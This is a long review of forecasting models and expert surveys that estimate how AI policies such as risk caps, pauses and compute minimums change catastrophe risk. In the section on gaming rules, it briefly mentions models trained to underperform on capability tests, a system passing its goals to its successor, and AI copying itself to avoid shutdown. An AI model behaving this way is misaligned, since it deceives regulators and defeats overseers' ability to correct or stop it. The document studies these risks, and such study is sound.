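The simulations represent safety knowledge as a stock, S, that reduces every later hazard. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Knowledge gained in the first month keeps protecting later systems, so early research reduces risk more than equally productive late research. Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. When safety gets 5 percent of compute, half of the learning comes from the lab watching its own systems, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of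 the safety share. Raising that share from 5 to 25 percent therefore makes learning only 1.62 times as fast, and devoting all compute to safety makes it 2.7 times as fast.

In the full-speed scenario, the hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, and the last three months account for three quarters of the total.

### Where the value of safety research comes from

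Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard of an AI catastrophe. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's two probabilities by treating the risk cap as if it were a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, after which development continues exactly as before. A 75 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk is 0.511. The pause itself adds a hazard of 0.018, so the knowledge gained during it has to satisfy

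0.018 + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

where σ is the knowledge gained per month. The solution is 0.086, which means that each month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. This is the fitted safety productivity.

The most important link in the model therefore comes from the project's holistic estimate that its cap would reduce the risk to around 40 percent. Gan also takes the 18 months, the 75 percent, the year of lead and the number of companies from the project, and says the results show what those judgments imply. So when the simulation's results match the project's view that a policy would help, the match is not independent support for either.

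The fit is also sensitive to the project's guess. If the project had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would give a σ of 0.037, and a month of research would remove only 3.6 percent of later hazard. Two people who disagree by 20 percentage points about one policy would therefore disagree by more than a factor of two about the productivity of safety research, and that difference would affect their estimates for every other policy.

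The full-speed probability matters less. Gan reruns the model with 25, 10 and 5 percent in place of 75, reducing both the cap and the hazard after the pause in proportion. The productivity needed to meet both the cap and the deadline doesn't change.

### Keeping a risk cap and a deadline at once

A government that promises both a risk cap and a limit on delay may be unable to keep both. Gan sets the cap at 4.92 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk by the end of the takeoff would be a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap. Safety research would have to halve that rate almost six times to meet the cap. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so meeting the cap takes at least 17.2 months.

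The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57, so if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, no policy in the model can meet both promises. A longer deadline would lower this threshold. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. With ten years of delay, the same calculation would require only about an eighth of the fitted productivity.

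The 57 percent figure is optimistic because it assumes no compute goes to developing AI. Gan therefore also looks for a policy that would work. In the best one found, the lab does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of the total rather than 50, and the rest goes to safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. Between 57 and 69 percent, the model doesn't show whether any policy would succeed.

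At the fitted productivity, the policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent. At the 69 percent limit, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk. Comparing this 8 percent with the 75 percent slightly understates the benefit, because full speed would also be more dangerous if research achieved less.

In the model, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, even though they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is small because compute keeps doubling, which puts most of the value in the later years. If the takeoff would have lasted 36 months at full speed, the loss rises to 43 percent. The model assumes that compute grows at the same rate under every policy, although a company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that growth.

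With better evidence about productivity, customers would lose much less under the policy. If a government could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the lab could stop capability work for only 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its compute. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, but still about half of the value over two years. The risk at the fitted productivity would be 8 percent.

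The cap alone guarantees little about total risk, since a hazard of 4.92 percent a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The total depends heavily on how a company complies, which a forecaster can't tell from the text of the rule. In Gan's model, a lab that waits until it reaches the cap, then slows just enough to stay there, leaves a 64.5 percent risk at the fitted productivity. A lab that spends its first year on safety research leaves a 2 percent risk under the same cap and deadline.

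### When customers pay for safety research

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan uses the same model to ask what a government could achieve with a much smaller loss to customers than a year-long stop to capability research would cause, and whether the compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Gan limits customers' loss to 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff, or about two average months of service. Over five years, that is 0.37 percent of the total value, about a thirty-fifth of the 13 percent above.

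If customers give up a constant share of compute, safety research can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent of the lab's compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent. Varying the share over time lowers the risk to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. Under this policy, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent once capability is halfway to its final level. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent.

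Early spending works better for two reasons. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger, most of which comes late. Customers also lose less, because early in the takeoff there is less compute to take away and the models they would use are weaker.

This policy delays nothing, so its whole benefit comes from safety investment. Letting the lab cut capability research too would reduce the risk by less than one more percentage point. Delay becomes more useful when the government will accept larger losses. If it lets customers lose 69 percent of their takeoff-period value, the best policy funded only by customers leaves a 30 percent risk, while one that also slows capability research leaves 21 percent.

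Whether compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research depends partly on what happens when the takeoff ends. If customers can immediately use the compute that capability research no longer needs, they lose a lot when the takeoff finishes late, and taking compute from them sacrifices less for the same reduction in risk. If they cannot, some of the compute should come from capability research. The answer also changes if capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute at the outset, because slowing it slightly then causes little delay. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so capability research's share could be above or below 64 percent.

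### How safety productivity changes the ranking of policies

Gan also compares versions of the AI Futures Project's options at different levels of safety productivity. Each rule in the table delays development by up to a year, except the safety minimum alone, which takes compute from customers without delaying development. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in every row. The numbers are reductions in risk in percentage points, so a minus sign means the rule raises the risk.

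| Productivity relative to the fitted value | Safety minimum alone | Compute minimums | Pause, research compute moved to safety | Pause, all compute to customers | Age limit on research models | Risk cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 15.3 | 20.8 | 6.4 | −12.1 | −24.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.9 | 34.7 | 35.0 | 8.2 | −6.4 | −20.8 |
| 1 | 29.1 | 58.6 | 54.8 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| 1.5 | 41.0 | 68.1 | 65.5 | 16.7 | 20.3 | 60.1 |

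Across a sixfold range of productivity, the benefit of the compute minimums varies from 15 to 68 points, and the risk cap goes from the worst option in the table to one of the best. Someone who thought the cap would reduce the risk to 60 percent, rather than 40, would infer a productivity slightly below 0.5, and at that productivity the same model predicts that a cap makes things worse.

The cap does badly at low productivity because it slows the lab late in the takeoff. At the fitted productivity, a lab at full speed doesn't reach the cap until month 13, when its systems are already dangerous. The lab then spends the extra months operating them at the highest hazard the law allows. If research achieves little in that time, the added state risk outweighs what the lab learns. The age limit also slows the lab late and has the same problem.

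If safety research achieved nothing, the compute minimums would raise the risk too, by 5.4 points, and the age limit would raise it by 16.8. A pause at the very beginning would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the lab has more compute when it resumes, so it passes through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time exposed to state risk. This result assumes that step risk depends only on the distance covered. If faster progress made each step more dangerous, the catch-up after the pause could cancel the benefit.

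The AI Futures Project prefers delay late in the takeoff, because each month should achieve more when much smarter AI systems could help with alignment research and governance. In Gan's model, if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, the cap lowers the risk by 65 points and the compute minimums lower it by 63. If productivity stays constant but half of what the lab learns stops applying to later systems, the minimums still lower the risk by 47 points, while the cap raises it by 2. Whether early or late delay is better therefore depends on how productivity changes with capability and how well knowledge carries over to stronger systems. Neither has been measured, and a forecaster who gives only an average value for safety productivity leaves out both.

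The best time to start a pause also depends on how research productivity changes and how much knowledge lasts. If productivity stays constant and knowledge lasts, a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety works best if it starts immediately, and it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best start is in month nine, which cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, but starting immediately still cuts it by 45.

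The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of the effect. The table keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent whatever the productivity, so AI has to be less dangerous when research is weaker. If the forecaster instead keeps the danger of the AI systems fixed, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent. The original cap then lowers it to 88 percent, with nearly 33 months of delay. An elicitation that asks experts about safety productivity has to specify whether they should hold the full-speed risk or the danger of the AI systems constant.

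### Limiting a variable or limiting the assessed risk

A regulator needs a new holistic estimate each time it applies the risk cap. In the AI Futures Project's design, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company will run over a coming period, and the government would enforce a limit on the weighted average of their estimates. The other options limit variables that an auditor can count or look up, so choosing between the risk cap and those options involves much the same trade-off as choosing between the two ways of forecasting.

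The project considers a well-run risk cap the ideal because the pace of development is only a proxy for risk. A limit on compute treats careful and reckless companies alike. A risk cap would have several benefits that fixed compute shares lack. A company could earn permission to go faster by adopting methods that are ten times less efficient but safer, by paying for better monitoring, or by withdrawing a system caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. Companies would also gain from agreeing to use safer methods. The cap would allow progress when the evidence for safety was strong, and humanity would get capable AI to work on its problems sooner.

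Gan's simulation leaves out most of these responses. Its lab can meet the cap only by slowing down and moving compute into safety research. The poor results at low productivity are therefore evidence against complying that way, rather than against every risk cap.

The project's objections to the policy it favours concern the assessors. Companies would press assessors to find that their AI isn't risky, and it is hard to build an institution that can resist such pressure. A hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that a judgment about risk was biased. Compute minimums, by contrast, would apply equally to every company. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but the violation would be easier to prove. The assessors might also be wrong. A risk report by the evaluation group METR, which the project cites as an example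 of outside assessment, contains no numerical estimates of risk.

A monthly cap gives companies little reason to invest in research that will only become useful years later, and it may not account for dangers that one company's progress creates elsewhere, for example when a rival steals its models. Another concern in the project is that a badly run cap could take the place of rules that are harder to game.

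Companies can game the other rules too. Before a pause, a company could generate the data it needs for later training. Under a customer minimum, it could count an outside firm as a customer while that firm produces training data and sends it back. It could also train its models to do badly on capability tests so that regulators see no need to tighten the limits. The project proposes bans on buying AI-generated data and on training on customers' data, interviews with whistleblowers, and further training of the models to reveal hidden abilities. In each case, an investigator would be looking for a specific prohibited act, whereas a biased risk estimate might leave no evidence.

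In Gan's model, the delay is also easier to forecast under fixed compute shares than under a risk cap. Fixed shares determine when each level of capability arrives, whatever the productivity of safety research, so only the effect on risk is uncertain. A risk cap fixes the hazard, but the delay depends on how productive safety research is. The same cap that causes a 12-month delay at the fitted productivity causes a 25-month delay if productivity is half as high, and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter as high. A year or two after a government adopted compute minimums, observers could compare the forecast delay with the actual one. Under a risk cap, an unexpectedly long delay might mean that safety research was unproductive, that the AI was more dangerous than expected, or that the assessors were too cautious.

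### How long to wait before launching superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. His model has no compute budget and no rival. Waiting reduces the chance that the launch kills everyone, but people go on dying of disease and old age in the meantime.

Bostrom assumes people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy whenever (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below 97 percent.

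Allowing for delay changes the answer considerably. If safety research lowers the risk at a continuous rate g per year, the set-up implies that the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (g + m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, for instance, the best time to launch is when it reaches 18.6 percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

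| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Here too, the productivity of safety research determines how long to wait. The longest waits are best when productivity is intermediate, because a short wait is enough when research is very productive and waiting is pointless when research achieves nothing.

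Gan's fitted productivity corresponds to a fall of about 64 percent a year. This is only roughly the same as the rate at which the risk of launching falls, but if we use it as that rate and start from a 75 percent risk, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 3.4 years. At a quarter of that productivity, the wait is 8.4 years. Both are much longer than the one year that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could wait without an agreement with China.

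Forecasters should not read Bostrom's waiting times as the ones that minimise the risk of catastrophe, because his objective is different. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk of launching with the background risk of other disasters. By Bostrom's account of that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety from waiting has fallen to the level of the background risk. With Gan's fitted productivity and a background risk of 0.08 points a year (the figure from the 2022 paper on AI timelines), minimising the chance of catastrophe would mean waiting about 6.7 years, compared with 3.4 under Bostrom's objective. Both figures use the same estimate of what safety research achieves and differ only in what is counted as a loss.

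A critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and that people would still quote it to argue for acceleration. The reply was that the interests of existing people are one part of a sound view, and are worth analysing separately even for someone who would not decide on that basis alone.

A more elaborate version of the model lets the speed of safety progress vary. Bostrom expects moderate progress until the first system capable of becoming a superintelligence exists. Researchers could then study the system and use it in their work, so progress would be very fast for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. After that, they would have solved the easier problems. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists, and in some it is worth developing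 the system faster to reach the period of fast progress sooner.

Gan's finding that early delay is best may not conflict with this, because Gan's takeoff begins only when AI can already automate software engineering. A pause in the first month of that takeoff could still come late by Bostrom's measure. Gan and Bostrom also agree that a large enough rise in the productivity of safety research would justify waiting for a more capable system. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

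Bostrom also models a launch decision that responds to evidence. Researchers don't know how dangerous the system is, and they test it again each time their work cuts its risk by another 20 percent. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time. Under the best policy, they launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This policy does better than a fixed delay, even though the tests can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Like the AI Futures Project's risk cap, it ties the delay to the assessed danger and helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

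## Expert surveys on speed, competition and intermediate goals

The simulations of delay depend on numbers that nobody has measured, and Gan had to infer the most important one from the AI Futures Project's overall guess. The alternative is to ask people to estimate such numbers directly. Since 2022, several groups have asked forecasters and AI experts about speed, competition and the goals that policy should aim for. None of these groups calculated how much a policy would change the risk of catastrophe.

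### How a launch affects the race

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast how a model's launch would affect competition and speed. The company worried that launching GPT-4 would intensify competition, which could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It called this "acceleration risk" and recruited forecasters with a strong record in forecasting competitions to predict how changes in the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They expected several changes to reduce it, including publicising the model more quietly than GPT-3 and waiting six months beyond the six OpenAI had already spent on safety work.

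These forecasters estimated how a decision affects intermediate variables, which is the first half of a decomposed estimate. But OpenAI published only the direction of the effects. It did not name the indicators, report the number of forecasters or their probabilities, or calculate a final figure for risk. Readers therefore can't tell how much six more months would have slowed the race. OpenAI called the approach "still experimental" and noted that quiet publicity has a limited effect when a product offers new, easy-to-use abilities.

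Nobody can score the forecast about delay, because OpenAI launched GPT-4 without waiting the extra six months. Every comparison between a policy and its absence has this problem, since only one of the two can be observed.

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a pause in AI development, ran a two-day workshop on AI policy. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, with five or six answering each question. Their median forecast was a 68 percent chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, or 51 percent if a set of policies on computer hardware were adopted. A developer counted as being at the forefront if it had trained a model with at least about a tenth of the compute used for the first transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution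 did.

The importance of that 17-point difference depends on how the number of developers affects risk. In Gan's main model of racing, a fifth developer adds no risk, so a policy that cut the number from twelve to eight would not reduce risk. It would be much more useful to know the chance of having three developers instead of four. Survey writers therefore need at least a rough risk model before they write the questions. Otherwise, experts may estimate a quantity that has no effect on risk in that model.

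### Which goals to aim for

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked more people about a wider range of options. In October and November 2022 the think tank wrote to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. It defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. An example from global health is developing cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 such goals for AI, and suggested others. They also described their overall plan for how humanity could manage advanced AI, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe and predicted when transformative AI would arrive.

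The public pages describe these questions but don't include the results. Anyone who wants a summary has to request access and follow a policy on sharing it. The answers also predate ChatGPT, and a Rethink Priorities staff member later acknowledged that the list of goals may now seem to have odd omissions.

Even the full results would not provide the numbers needed for a risk model. An expert might welcome funding for a goal because it is cheap or neglected, while expecting it to reduce risk very little.

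One critic argues that such surveys are the wrong way to find good intermediate goals. The critic would instead start from the outcome to avoid, such as everyone dying, and reason backward to what has to happen first, while other people challenge each step. Researchers would separately gather information on the available options. This process would mainly aim to discover goals and obstacles that nobody had thought of, whereas a survey mostly collects opinions about goals already on the list. The critic accepts that surveys help a community learn what its members believe.

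This objection has some force, because an effect nobody lists can cancel a policy's entire benefit, as the compute rule's help to followers did in the invented example. But reasoning backward produces a chain of events without probabilities, so someone still has to ask experts for them.

### Building a conditional tree

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, combined backward reasoning with numerical estimates. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named an event, at least 10 percent likely, that would make extinction look more probable, and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. By default, interviewees did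 this for three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, with each event building on the one before.

A separate team turned the events into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers chose 13 for closer study, mostly from those that looked most informative, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these. Eleven experts who were worried about AI answered random subsets of the 13. On average, the experts put the risk of extinction at 16.8 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25 percent.

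To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value of information, which measures how far a person expects the answer to a question to change their estimate of the risk. Let p be someone's current probability of extinction and c the probability of the event. Let r₁ be the probability of extinction if the event happens and r₀ the probability if it doesn't. The value of information is then

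c × D(r₁) + (1 − c) × D(r₀)

where D(r) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) measures how far a revised probability is from the old one. An event scores highly only if it would change the person's mind considerably and has a reasonable chance of happening. Dividing the result by −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the value of knowing for certain whether extinction will occur, gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the question would resolve.

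One superforecaster, for example, gave a 0.5 percent chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs. This forecaster's probability of extinction would rise from 0.1 to 10 percent if that happened and fall to about 0.05 percent if it didn't. The formula gives this answer a share of 25 percent, which contributes 3.1 percentage points to the question's average of 3.55 percent. The other seven superforecasters barely changed their estimates.

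The table shows some of the results. Relative risk is the probability of extinction if the event happens, divided by the person's current probability.

| Event | Relative risk, superforecasters | Uncertainty resolved, superforecasters | Relative risk, experts | Uncertainty resolved, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, housing or jobs by 2030 | 13.4 | 3.55% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
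| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 2.5 | 1.68% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
| AI arms race, or heavy investment with no dominant company, by 2030 | 1.0 | 0.26% | 1.1 | 0.37% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power, by 2050 | 2.4 | 1.59% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| Heavy AI investment and little attention to safety by 2070 | 1.3 | 0.54% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| No AI system by 2070 that is both highly capable and aligned | 0.8 | 0.37% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

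The superforecasters' top question overall was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would fail to respond effectively. It resolved 6.34 percent of their uncertainty. The experts did not see this question. None of the differences between question scores was statistically significant, so the exact ranking means little.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those produced by reasoning backward in the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. But the method took a lot of work, and the experts were much keener to suggest questions than to estimate probabilities for them.

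### From relative risks to multipliers

The question about an arms race is the closest to the competition channel, and it hardly changed either group's estimate. Its relative risk needs converting before it can go into a risk model, because it compares a world with a race to the expert's current estimate, which already allows for the chance of a race. A multiplier compares a world with a race to a world without one. The four experts who answered gave the event a 38 percent chance on average and a relative risk of 1.1. For one person holding both averages, the multiplier would be

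1.1 × 0.62 / (1 − 0.38 × 1.1) = 1.17

This happens to be close to the 1.15 in the invented example, but it only weakly supports that number. The event could result from rivalry between the United States and China or from heavy private investment with no dominant company, and racing models treat hostility and the number of rivals as separate causes of danger.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that links in a conditional tree also don't have to be causal. For example, AI systems locking people out of their bank accounts might be a sign of careless development everywhere. A government that banned the practice would remove the sign but not the carelessness, so the risk of extinction might not change. The most informative questions are therefore good candidates for a warning system, but the events they describe are not necessarily good targets for policy.

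Reading such links as causes can be misleading, as the final row of the table shows. The lack of a capable and aligned AI system raised the experts' estimates of the risk but lowered the superforecasters'. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody had built highly capable AI at all. A policy that prevented alignment from succeeding would presumably not reduce the risk.

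Seven of the superforecasters later took part in a survey that came closer to a full decomposition. They estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of four events, and the probability of extinction given each combination. Their combined answers implied a risk of 0.94 percent, nearly four times the earlier average of 0.25 percent. Two of them had also raised their overall estimates, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. They may have changed their minds because they thought through the combinations, or because of events in the seven months or more between the surveys.

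Those two changes cannot explain the whole increase, because they would have raised the average to at most about 0.8 percent. The rest probably comes from how the researchers combined the answers. They averaged the probabilities of each combination across people, averaged the conditional risks separately, and then multiplied the two averages. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance and a 50 percent risk of extinction if it happens, and another gives it a 50 percent chance and a 1 percent risk. If there is no other danger, each puts the total risk at 0.5 percent, but averaging each part first gives 25.5 percent × 25.5 percent, or about 6.5 percent. To average a panel's overall estimates, an analyst should calculate each person's total risk before combining them.

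Many of the superforecasters' conditional estimates were also inconsistent at first. Some implied that the event and extinction both happening was more likely than extinction happening at all. The survey software flagged these answers and prompted the forecasters to revise them. Without such a check, inconsistent answers could enter a risk model unnoticed.

### Locating a disagreement

Supporters of breaking an estimate into parts say that this shows where experts disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, where McCaslin and colleagues work, tested something close to this in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read, debated and looked for questions whose answers would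 change their minds about an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Most of the questions would have answers by 2030.

The worried group's median probability fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

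Some of the answers did narrow down the disagreement, which the overall risk estimates alone could not have done. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. If only AI at that level could cause an existential catastrophe, dividing the final median risk estimates of 0.12 and 20 percent by these figures puts the risk given such AI at about 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the worried group. Nearly all of the disagreement is then about what happens once powerful AI exists, rather than whether it will exist this century.

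The participants were less successful at finding what divided them about the later stages. One of the best questions they found, which will be answered in 2030, is expected to close only about 5 percent of the median pair's gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 points. Another strong question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities mattered little, although people often argue about them.

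The questions that the worried participants found most informative were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. More research into one group's main uncertainty would therefore often not change the other group's views. Both groups also found the question of whether their peers would change their minds highly informative, but a risk model could not treat this as a cause of catastrophe.

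Several weak questions together might explain more of the gap, but the institute never asked how their answers were correlated. An AI system that can copy itself is more likely to exist if AI can also write and deploy other AI systems, so participants would learn less from both facts together than the sum of the two separate scores.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how fast the world changes and how far to trust theory. Sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted arguments with many logical steps. The worried group began with the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. However, the two groups gave fairly similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next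 thousand years, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics. A large part of their disagreement about risk by 2100 is therefore about timing.

People who disagree about the baseline risk may still agree on the fraction of it that a policy removes, and the data on conditional trees give some support for this. The experts' average baseline there was 67 times the superforecasters', but on the 13 questions that both groups answered, their average relative risks typically differed by a factor of only 1.7. The largest difference, a factor of seven, came from the superforecaster whose estimate rose a hundredfold. Some of this agreement is uninformative because many relative risks were close to 1 in both groups. On a few questions, one group's average was above 1 and the other's was below. Also, neither group was asked to estimate a policy's effect. Still, the results suggest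 that in a survey about policies, the two groups might agree more on relative risks than on probabilities of catastrophe.

### Experts who think in different variables

A survey that gives everyone the same channels assumes everyone divides up the problem the same way. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on expert elicitation, questions this assumption because people use different "primitives", the basic concepts with which they understand a subject. In the essay's example, Arjun thinks in terms of institutional competence, so two questions about how governments would handle different crises are nearly the same question to him. Bernice thinks about each crisis separately, so she needs both questions.

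The four channels could cause the same difficulty. One expert might believe that everything depends on how seriously company leaders take the danger, and that leaders who do will spend more on safety, race less and slow down when necessary. That expert's multipliers for speed, competition and safety investment would all rest on this one belief, so the errors in them would be strongly correlated. An engineer who thinks about the difficulty of particular alignment problems might have clear views on safety productivity but only a guess about racing.

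The essay's remedy is for experts to exchange models. Each expert draws a tree of events and estimates its probabilities, then estimates the probabilities in the other's tree. This can show whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters or how it relates to other events. It can also reveal a factor one of them overlooked. For the compute rule, a forecaster might estimate a 29 percent cut in the hazard using the four channels, and a 10 percent cut (an invented figure) using a colleague's model based on the attitudes of company leaders. The difference would show how much the estimate depends on the model's structure, which the confidence interval on a single multiplier cannot capture.

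Estimating conditional probabilities can also change an expert's overall estimate. In the essay's example, someone first puts the probability of an outcome at 10 percent, then considers a related event and gives conditional estimates that imply 13 percent. The essay's formula for the value of information deliberately allows such inconsistencies, on the grounds that a question that changes someone's mind must be informative. That makes sense when choosing what to think about next, but in a risk model the expert still has to decide which estimate to use.

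There is little evidence for the method. At a forecasting conference in 2023, half the participants wrote questions that might be relevant to a hard long-range forecast, and the other half judged them. Questions from a specially trained language model scored higher on average than the participants' questions. The tournament was very small and did not test whether exchanging models makes anyone's forecasts more accurate.

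### Forecasts conditional on the pace of AI

The closest thing to a published expert estimate of the link between speed and risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's survey from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The survey's slow scenario is one in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

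| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts expected the pace of AI progress to make less difference to some other harms. The median expert forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, about 52 percent more. In written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

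The institute writes only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. As with Greenblatt's plans, the scenarios differ in more than speed, and some of the other differences affect the danger directly. A policy that turned rapid progress into slow progress would therefore not necessarily remove four fifths of the risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve. If it is easy, progress is rapid 80 percent of the time, and if it is hard, only 20 percent of the time. AI that is easy to improve is also harder to control, whatever the pace, so the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is:

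| | Rapid progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to improve | 12% | 6% |
| AI is hard to improve | 2% | 1% |

Someone who learns that progress is rapid should think it 80 percent likely that AI is easy to improve, which makes the risk 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 percent. If they learn instead that progress is slow, they should think it 20 percent likely, which makes the risk 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 percent. These two totals match the median expert's answers for 2100. But slowing down only halves the risk in each row, so a policy that slowed a world otherwise headed for rapid progress would reduce its risk from 10 to 5 percent. The risk would not fall to 2 percent because a law cannot make AI harder to improve.

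Other differences could make the gap between the conditional estimate and the policy's effect larger or smaller. The scenarios describe AI in general, whereas an American law might slow only American companies. If a law holds back development while chips keep getting cheaper, progress could speed up sharply when the law ends. This is less likely if a technical obstacle is slowing progress. Some panel members expected early accidents to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe on this scale. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. Estimates for the rapid scenario may therefore already include part of the benefit of regulation.

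In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) illustrates the same problem with an election. A bad economy in 2027 may be more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, but only because a bad economy helped them win. One possible solution is to add the hidden causes as conditions. In the invented example, asking about rapid and slow progress separately for each row would recover the correct factor of two. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but an AI forecaster could work through them at little cost.

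The list of conditions should include only facts that the policy doesn't change. Holding the leader's margin fixed, for example, would hide any harm the policy did by shrinking that margin. AI forecasters may not yet be reliable enough for this. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but when the institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional ones. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which they can't do with a real policy.

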